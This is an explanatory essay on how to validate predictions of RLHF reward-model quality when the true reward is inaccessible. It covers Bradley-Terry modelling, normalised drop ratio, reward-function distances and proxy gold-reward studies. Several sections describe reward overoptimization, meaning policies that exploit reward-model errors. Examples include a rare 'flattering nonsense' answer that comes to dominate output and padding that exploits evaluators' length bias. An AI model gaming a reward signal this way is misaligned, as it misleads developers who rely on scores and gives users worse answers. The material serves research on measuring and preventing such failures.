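# Validating predictions of a reward model's performance when the true reward function is inaccessible

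## What is being predicted, and why the true reward cannot be consulted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks with simulated robots and Atari games, and RLHF has since become a standard stage in making chatbots.

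A developer may have a dozen candidate reward models but only enough money to train a language model against one or two. The developer usually chooses with a cheap test, holding back some of the human comparisons and counting how often each reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In doing so, the developer predicts that the reward model that does better on the test will yield the better language model. Checking this prediction seems to require knowing how good the resulting language models are by the standard of what people really want, and nobody has that standard in a form that a computer can evaluate.

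### From comparisons to a policy

One item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer.

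To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden worth $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in worth:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

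If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 7.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

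The language model that learns from the scores is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the policy. There are two common ways of putting a reward model to work on it. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top scorer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) changes the parameters. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy a small step towards the kinds of response that scored well, clipping each step so that no single update goes too far. It then repeats the cycle with fresh responses. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the initial policy $\pi_0$, so that the quantity to maximize is

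$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the KL divergence, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

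KL divergence also serves as a yardstick for how hard someone has optimized. For best-of-n, many papers give it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to about 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because the same response hardly ever turns up twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which for 16 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million is below 0.0005. A more mundane trap is the choice of logarithm. Wen, Lou and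 colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, take it to base 2, and if one changes only the logarithm in the formula, 16 samples come out at 3.06.

The penalty exists because reward models have faults that optimization exploits. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the typical pattern, called overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true preference levels off and then declines. Liu and colleagues list its symptoms as repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model scores highly but people judge to be poor.

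### The reward model, the predictor and the validation

Discussions of reward-model quality often run together a reward model, a measurement made on it, and a study of whether the measurement is worth anything. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. A predictor takes a whole reward model and returns a number that is supposed to forecast how good a policy the reward model will produce. The commonest predictor is test accuracy. Given $m$ held-out comparisons, with $y_w$ the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the other,

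$$\text{Accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big\{\, r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i}) \,\big\}$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Validating the predictor means taking many reward models, computing the accuracy of each, optimizing a policy against each, and seeing whether the more accurate reward models produced the better policies.

Each of these steps has its own unit of evidence. A benchmark of several thousand comparisons can measure one reward model's accuracy to within a percentage point or two. But a study of ten reward models has only ten cases from which to learn whether accuracy predicts policy quality, however many comparisons went into each accuracy figure. The steps also need different ground truth. Ordinary preference labels are enough to train a reward model and compute its accuracy. Only the validation requires judging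 the finished policies, which is hard to do without a true standard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the distance between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces.

### Measuring how much a policy loses

To say how good a policy is, theorists posit a golden reward function $r^*$, which gives every response the score it deserves by the standard of what people really want. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average golden reward of the responses that a policy $\pi$ produces. Optimizing against an imperfect reward model gives a policy with a lower $J$ than one could have had, and the shortfall is the policy regret. Wen and colleagues adapt a definition from earlier theoretical work:

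$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

The maximum and minimum are taken over all policies within the same KL divergence of the initial policy. A regret of 0 means that $\pi$ is as good as the best of these policies, and 1 means that it is as bad as the worst.

Nobody can compute this for a language model, because nobody can find the best policy within a given distance. As a workable stand-in Wen and colleagues propose the normalised drop ratio, or NDR. Let $\pi$ be the policy that results from optimizing against the reward model, and $\pi^*$ the one that results from optimizing against the golden reward function with exactly the same algorithm and settings. Then

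$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Despite its name, the "drop ratio" (NDR) measures the share of the possible gain that the policy keeps, so a value of 1 is perfect and the regret is $1 - \text{NDR}$. The paper plots NDR itself under the label of policy regret. The positive correlation it reports between accuracy and "regret" therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to keep more of the gain.

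NDR and accuracy can diverge. Suppose a policy has written four responses to a prompt, with golden rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10. One reward model ranks them correctly except for swapping the bottom two, while another swaps only the top two.

| Response | Golden reward | Score, bottom two swapped | Score, top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 2 |

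Four responses make six pairs, and each reward model has exactly one pair the wrong way round, so both have an accuracy of 5/6. Now let each pick its top scorer. Without a reward model, a random pick earns 3.25 on average, the mean of the four. With the golden reward function one would pick D and earn 10, a gain of 6.75. The model with the bottom two swapped also picks D, and its NDR is 1. The model with the top two swapped picks C and earns 2, which is less than a random pick would have earned:

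$$\text{NDR} = \frac{2 - 3.25}{10 - 3.25} \approx -0.19$$

A developer with only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to choose between them.

Part of the damage comes from the size of the gap between C and D. Had D been worth 3 instead of 10, the same swap would have left an NDR of 0.33, which is poor but still better than picking at random. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, because it counts any swap as one error, whether the two responses are nearly equal or one is mediocre and the other excellent. Wen and colleagues include essentially this NDR calculation among the metrics they test, with five responses per prompt and an average over prompts. The example is deliberately extreme. Over thousands of prompts, a real reward model will make errors at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and if all reward models made them in similar proportions, accuracy would rank the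 models well enough. How similar the proportions are has to be measured, and in Wen and colleagues' study, reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of noticeably different quality.

The example also shows that $1 - \text{NDR}$ differs from the theoretical regret. If the permitted policies are those that return any one of the four responses, the best earns 10 and the worst 0, so the regret of picking C is 0.8, while $1 - \text{NDR}$ is 1.19. The theoretical regret cannot exceed 1. NDR is 0 for the initial policy and negative whenever optimization has made things worse, which is probably more useful to know. NDR can also exceed 1 under PPO. Christiano and colleagues found tasks on which an agent trained on human comparisons beat one trained on the game's or simulator's real reward, and they suggest that human feedback may be better shaped for learning.

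### Why nobody can query the golden reward function

In theoretical work, $r^*$ is a function that can be evaluated at any point. For a language model, it would have to summarize what people want, which we can learn only from people. Casper, Davies and colleagues state in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the standard account assumes a human whose desires are consistent with some reward function. People do disagree, with reported agreement rates of 63% to 77%, but even if the assumption holds, their feedback provides far less information than values of $r^*$ would.

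One reason the true reward cannot be consulted is that human feedback is too scarce. Christiano and colleagues call using it directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a reward model so that they would need feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, each a second or two long. Language-model experiments can require millions of ratings. For best-of-n, Wen and colleagues had each reward model score 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts, about 3.5 million responses. At 3 seconds each, a person would need some 2,900 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the actual time would be longer because reading a page of text takes longer than watching a two-second clip. The ratings for best-of-n could in principle be collected once and reused,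 but this would not work for PPO, because the responses that need scoring depend on the scores given to earlier ones.

The judgments are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers also become more random as the two options get closer in reward.

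Comparisons also record only which response a person liked better, not by how much, and that missing information decided the four-response example. The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one response is from how often it wins, assuming that a response that wins more often is worth more. Casper and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. The evaluator values B at 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will rank A higher. Numerical ratings avoid this problem, but people calibrate them poorly and find them harder to give.

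Human judges can in principle check whether a predictor puts reward models in the right order, but they cannot measure what fraction of the possible gain each one keeps. Once training is over, people can compare samples from the finished policies, and with enough comparisons they can establish which of two policies they prefer. They cannot supply $J(\pi^*)$, which is in the denominator of NDR, because that would require training a policy on the golden reward function itself. For a fixed starting policy and fixed settings, though, $J(\pi_0)$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the same for every reward model in the study, so ranking reward models by NDR gives the same order as ranking them by the golden reward of their policies.

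### Direct and indirect evaluation

When the true reward function is known, a researcher can evaluate a reward model directly by measuring how far the two functions differ. But Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that people use reward learning when they cannot write down the true function. Casper and colleagues conclude that direct evaluation is impossible in most cases. Researchers can then only evaluate the reward model indirectly, by optimizing a policy against it and judging what the policy produces.

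This takes a lot of compute because PPO needs repeated rounds of sampling and updating. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on forecasting the results of such training, notes that the reward model must also score every response, so training against a large reward model takes even more compute. A single run is a normal part of development, but validating a predictor requires a run for each reward model in the study, and predictors are meant to avoid such runs.

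Indirect evaluation also mixes up two sources of failure. When a policy turns out badly, Michaud and colleagues note, one often cannot tell whether the reward model was wrong or the training algorithm failed to optimize a good one. The outcome depends on the algorithm, the size of the policy, the computing budget and many settings that engineers choose by habit, and Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows which of these choices matter most. NDR partly separates the two sources, because the policy in its denominator comes from the same algorithm with the same settings, so a weak optimizer holds back both policies. But NDR needs a golden reward function to optimize, so it can be used only in experiments where the researcher has chosen a function to stand in for the true reward.

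A good policy can also hide a bad reward model. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a grid game in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. When they tested the model on hand-made scenes, they found that it gave a score near 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which in the training data happened only when the agent was standing on the block. Policies trained on this reward model still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals, so the model would have passed an evaluation based on policy performance. The researchers then describe a game in which the reward model would fail completely. It contains an object that deletes the goal blocks on contact, and the agent would head for that object and earn nothing.

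More money would help with the expense, and repeated runs with different settings would help somewhat with the confusion. Neither would address the last difficulty that Casper and colleagues raise, which is that human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the policy. They cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A reward model trained on the choices of such evaluators would get no signal to penalize the errors they missed, so the policy would keep making those errors, and the same evaluators would miss them again when judging the policy.

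## What mathematical theory can and cannot guarantee

Several theorems relate a reward model's errors to policy regret, which could let developers skip many of the training runs that validation otherwise requires. However, some of their premises involve the true reward function, which developers cannot access, so a correct theorem can still leave them with nothing they can compute.

### Distances between reward functions

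The most direct way to check a reward model is to measure its distance from the true reward function, but subtracting one set of scores from the other gives misleading answers, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. By this measure, multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far from the original, even though both rank policies the same way. A function with tiny scores is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

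*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores the harmless differences. It comes from research on agents that act step by step, such as robots, where the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

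A difference in scale is harmless, and so is potential shaping, in which a designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A robot might gain extra reward for approaching its goal and lose it again when it moves away. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the robot can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

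EPIC first strips out the shaping. It replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping that adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for arriving at $s'$ also takes $\Phi(s')$ off every reward for leaving it. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ is an average over rewards for leaving $s'$, so it is lower by exactly the amount that the arrival reward gained. The next term does the same for $s$, and the last removes any constant. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping become identical.

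EPIC then draws many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution", scores each with both standardized functions, and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of scores. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the factor of 100 no longer matters.

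For a chatbot, one can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Shaping then adds a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it never changes which response scores highest. Rescaling the scores can change the policy, however, because developers subtract a KL penalty with strength $\tau$, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\tau$. Two reward models at an EPIC distance of 0 can therefore produce different policies unless the developer adjusts the penalty.

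Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the golden reward $R^*$, $\pi$ the best policy under the learned reward $R$, and $G$ the total discounted golden reward. Then

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R^*\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R^*, R)$$

Here $\lVert R^*\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the golden reward, and $K$ measures coverage: at every time step, each policy makes any given transition at most $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. If rewards range from $-M$ to $M$, regret cannot exceed $2M/(1-\gamma)$ even without the theorem. When the typical reward is close to $M$ in size, the theorem improves on this limit only for distances below $1/(8K)$, which is 0.0125 for $K = 10$. Uniform coverage keeps $K$ finite and perhaps tolerable in a small maze, but for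 responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would spread over about $10^{470}$ possibilities, so $K$ could be enormous.

EPIC did better in practice than the bound suggests. In PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get round a wall to a goal, Gleave and colleagues knew the true reward and generated training data from it. They learned one reward function by regression on the true values, one from preference comparisons, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They measured each learned function's distance from the true reward, then used that function to train policies, with nine runs each, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

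| Reward function | Distance, random exploration | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture of both | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
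| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the distance clearly separates the two good learned functions from the two bad ones. But four functions in two clusters are weak evidence that it can make finer distinctions. In the changed maze, the preference-trained function was farther from the true reward than the regression-trained function was, yet it produced better policies than either of them.

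Gleave and colleagues designed the last function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and the expert policy gains nothing by going there, so with data from either, Mirage looks better than every learned function, yet policies trained on it perform terribly. The mixture of random and expert behaviour exposes the problem because it often gets round the wall and then wanders. But the mixture requires an expert policy, and for a language model nobody has the policy that is best under the golden reward.

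Later work fixed two weaknesses of EPIC. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates learned reward functions on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that draws the next state from a model of the environment instead. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC under random exploration placed a preference-trained reward function slightly closer to the true reward than a regression-trained one (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on it earned only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression-trained one. DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050). DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, and it assumes that the environment won't change much after testing.

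STARC, a distance proposed by Skalse and colleagues, gives a better guarantee than EPIC because its bound is relative to the gap between what the best and worst policies earn, as in the definition of policy regret. EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the true reward, which can be huge even when that gap is tiny. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound: whenever the STARC distance is large, there is a pair of policies for which following the learned reward loses a correspondingly large amount. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In large environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and an equivalent shaped version was about 0.90 instead of 0. The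 estimates still ranked the reward functions sensibly, but they were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

All three distances need the golden reward function as an input. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying for it once. Query the golden reward a finite number of times, build a substitute $R_P$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and compare every reward model with the substitute. By the triangle inequality,

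$$D(R, R^*) \le D(R, R_P) + \varepsilon$$

This is probably the clearest theoretical argument for using a substitute, and it shows how good the substitute has to be. The inequality allows each distance to be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, so a ranking of two reward models is certain only if their distances from the substitute differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. If the first column of PointMaze distances had come from a substitute, ranking the preference-trained function and the states-only AIRL function with certainty would require an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.25, which means a correlation of at least 0.87 between the substitute and the golden reward. Ranking the regression and preference-trained functions would require a correlation above 0.999. Finding $\varepsilon$ requires comparing the substitute with golden reward values, which don't exist for human preference.

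### Errors too rare for the test set

Mirage exploits a general weakness of test sets. Skalse and colleagues note that good results on a test set apply only to data distributed like the test set, and that optimization changes the distribution. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which concludes in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

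A single prompt with a finite list of responses is enough to see why. Let $D(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the test data, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the reward model's average absolute error there. The policy returns the top-scoring response $\hat{y}$, while the best response is $y^*$. Since the reward model scores $\hat{y}$ at least as high as $y^*$, any loss must come from its errors on these two responses:

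$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat{y}) \;\le\; |r^*(y^*) - r(y^*)| + |r(\hat{y}) - r^*(\hat{y})| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{D(y^*),\, D(\hat{y})\}}$$

A low error guarantees low regret if it is small compared with the probability of the rarer of the two responses. But for any fixed error above zero, a terrible response can be so rare in the test data that the reward model can give it the top score without exceeding that error.

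Take a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under the initial policy | Golden reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flattering nonsense | 0.0001 | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.0002. If a tester draws pairs of different responses from the initial policy, the reward model orders 99.96% of them correctly. A test set of 2,500 such pairs contains, on average, one pair that includes the flattering response.

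Optimizing with a KL penalty ideally produces a policy that multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\tau = 0.2$, the average golden reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, the flattering response appears 2.7% of the time, and the NDR is 0.88. With $\tau = 0.1$, the flattering response makes up 81% of the output, the average golden reward falls to 0.19, and the NDR is −2.29. The reward model's average score rises from 0.75 to 0.99 with $\tau = 0.2$ and to 1.81 with $\tau = 0.1$, so a developer who watched only that score would prefer the policy with the lower golden reward. Best-of-n is safer here, since with 16 samples the flattering response appears and wins only 0.16% of the time. With 1,280 samples, the number that Wen and colleagues used, it wins 12% of the time.

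A developer can check part of the premise by using the initial policy's probabilities for the new responses, which also go into the KL divergence, to see whether training has led the policy to produce responses of a kind that the test hardly covered. The developer cannot compute $\varepsilon$ without golden rewards, or look up $D(y^*)$ without knowing the best response.

The bound in this form is also useless for real text, because any particular response of 100 tokens may have a probability around $10^{-30}$. Reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, so the important quantity in practice is presumably how often the test data contain a given *kind* of response, such as flattery. A theorem based on that frequency would require an assumption about which responses count as similar for a given reward model.

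### What preference data leave undetermined

Unlimited data on every response would solve the problem of rare responses, but preference data would still not determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses $f(R)$ to denote the data that a reward function $R$ would generate. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow down the true reward function $R^*$ only to the set of functions that satisfy $f(R) = f(R^*)$. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. If every function in the set leads to the same optimal policy, someone who only wants that policy can pick any of them.

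How much of the reward function preference data leave undetermined depends on how people choose between responses. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlimited data determine the probability $P$ that they prefer one response to another, and the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. The rewards are then known up to a constant for each prompt, which, like potential-based shaping, does not change which policy is optimal.

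If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards. The four responses A to D again have golden rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10, but rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same error-free comparisons. A policy that answers D half the time and A half the time earns 5 on average under the first set of rewards and 1.5 under the second, while a policy that always answers C earns 2 under both. Error-free comparisons between responses therefore cannot show which policy is better. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to determine this only because it includes an assumption about people's mistakes.

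*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), shows that inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour requires assumptions about how they choose actions. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns what the person wants into what the person does. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

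Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for simplicity doesn't help to choose among the many explanations that fit a person's behaviour. If a sensible explanation consists of planner $p$ and reward $R$, then a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, together with the reward $-R$, predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple. Some degenerate explanations, such as that the person has no preferences and happens to act this way, are simpler than the sensible one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

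The Bradley-Terry formula has the same symmetry. A person who wants good answers and tends to pick the better one produces the same votes as a person who wants bad answers and tends to pick the worse one. Chatbot developers don't worry about the second case, and Armstrong and Mindermann would not expect them to, since people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself.

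Milder versions of the ambiguity are harder to dismiss. Suppose that, with content held equal, people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Perhaps they value the extra detail, or perhaps length impresses them and they would be happier with the short answer. A policy that pads its answers is doing well in the first case and exploiting a bias in the second. Collecting more of these comparisons will make the 60% estimate more precise, but it won't show which explanation is right.

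Some of the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions can be tested without a golden reward function. The model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, and researchers with enough repeated votes can check whether this holds. Even a perfect fit would not show that the votes express what people want, so a validation study has to state an assumption about this, for example that a careful expert's choice counts for more than a hurried one.

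### From accuracy to expected gain

The results so far concern worst cases. Wen and colleagues instead ask what one should expect on average, if the errors of the reward model are plain noise. They assume that

$$r = r^* + z$$

where golden rewards have a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_r^2$, and the noise $z$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and independent of $r^*$. Both have mean zero. Picking the highest scores then picks lucky noise along with real quality, an effect that Wen and colleagues call Regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

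Under these assumptions test accuracy determines everything. The correlation between reward model and golden reward is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

Take two responses and look at the difference in their golden rewards and the difference in their scores. These differences are also jointly normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. After rescaling, one can write the first as $U$ and the second as $\rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V$, with $U$ and $V$ independent standard normal variables. The point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the two differences have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. Together they take up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of all directions, so

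$$A = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Wen and colleagues evaluate the integral for accuracy numerically, but it has the closed form $\tfrac12 + \arctan(\sigma_r/\sigma)/\pi$. This equals $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, because $\arctan(\sigma_r/\sigma) = \arcsin\rho$.

The other half of the calculation is the golden reward to expect from a response with score $c$. For normal variables it is $\rho^2 c$. Of any gain in the reward model's score, the share that is real is therefore

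$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

This share differs from NDR because noise spreads out the reward model's scores, making the gains in those scores larger than the gains in golden reward that were achievable. Part of the shortfall is therefore gain that was never available. For best-of-n, the expected golden reward of the chosen response is $\rho$ times the expected golden reward from choosing with the golden reward function, for any $n$, so NDR equals $\rho$ in this model.

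| Test accuracy $A$ | NDR under best-of-n, $\rho$ | Real share of the reward model's gain, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At an accuracy of exactly two thirds, the real share would be one quarter. Raising accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75 nearly doubles it. The difference between $\rho$ and $\rho^2$ also matters when comparing data with the formula. Wen and colleagues normalize the scores before estimating the real share. If this gives both reward functions the same spread, the model predicts a result of $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$.

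The accuracy in the formula is agreement with the golden reward function, but developers measure agreement with human labels, some of which are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 0.75 has a true accuracy of about 0.81, and the real share is 0.69 instead of 0.50. This correction is only approximate, because label errors are more common on close pairs.

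The assumption of independent normal noise is harder to accept. As long as accuracy is above one half, the model implies that more optimization always increases golden reward, though by a reduced amount. It therefore cannot produce the decline that people observe in overoptimization, and Wen and colleagues found cases that deviated from the predicted curve. In the example with the flattering response, an accuracy of 99.96% would imply a real share above 0.99999. But the actual policy became far worse than it was at the start, because the entire error was on one response and optimization favored that response.

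Errors that depend on a feature of the text can do similar damage without being rare at any given value of that feature. Suppose that longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but the reward model has learned only that longer is better. If nearly all test responses have between 100 and 300 words, the reward model will rank them well. A policy trained with PPO isn't restricted to that range, and can write 1,000 words if the score keeps rising. The error is close to zero at the tested lengths and grows steadily as optimization makes responses longer. Independent noise wouldn't consistently favor long answers, because it lowers their scores as often as it raises them.

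Nobody can directly check whether $z = r - r^*$ is independent of $r^*$, because computing $z$ requires golden rewards. But a developer can plot the reward model's scores for many responses to a prompt. The sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so a clearly lopsided histogram would refute the assumption that $r^*$ and $z$ are independent and normal. A bell-shaped histogram is little evidence for that assumption, and a response that appears once in 10,000 samples would barely be visible in it.

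## Putting a larger reward model in the place of human preference

Researchers cannot observe the golden reward function, but they can treat an existing function as golden and then calculate the errors of every reward model and the NDR of every policy. They usually choose a reward model larger than the ones under study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this method to trace how golden reward rises and falls as optimization proceeds. Doing so takes many precise measurements of small effects, and human labels would have cost too much.

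### The original procedure

The study had five steps.

1. The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and treated its scores as the golden reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, the response with the higher golden score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing.
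3. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. The training data contained only the winner of each pair, not the golden scores.
4. They optimized policies against these reward models, using best-of-n and PPO.
5. They scored the resulting responses with the golden model, shifting the scale so that the initial policy averaged 0.

For best-of-n, one pool of responses is enough for every value of $n$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilds the study with open models, explains the calculation. When $N$ responses to a prompt are sorted from lowest to highest reward model score, the response in position $i$ has the highest score in a random subset of size $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, because the other $n-1$ members must all come from the $i-1$ responses below it.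 Averaging the golden scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected golden reward for that $n$. Building the pool takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

Gao and colleagues plotted golden reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

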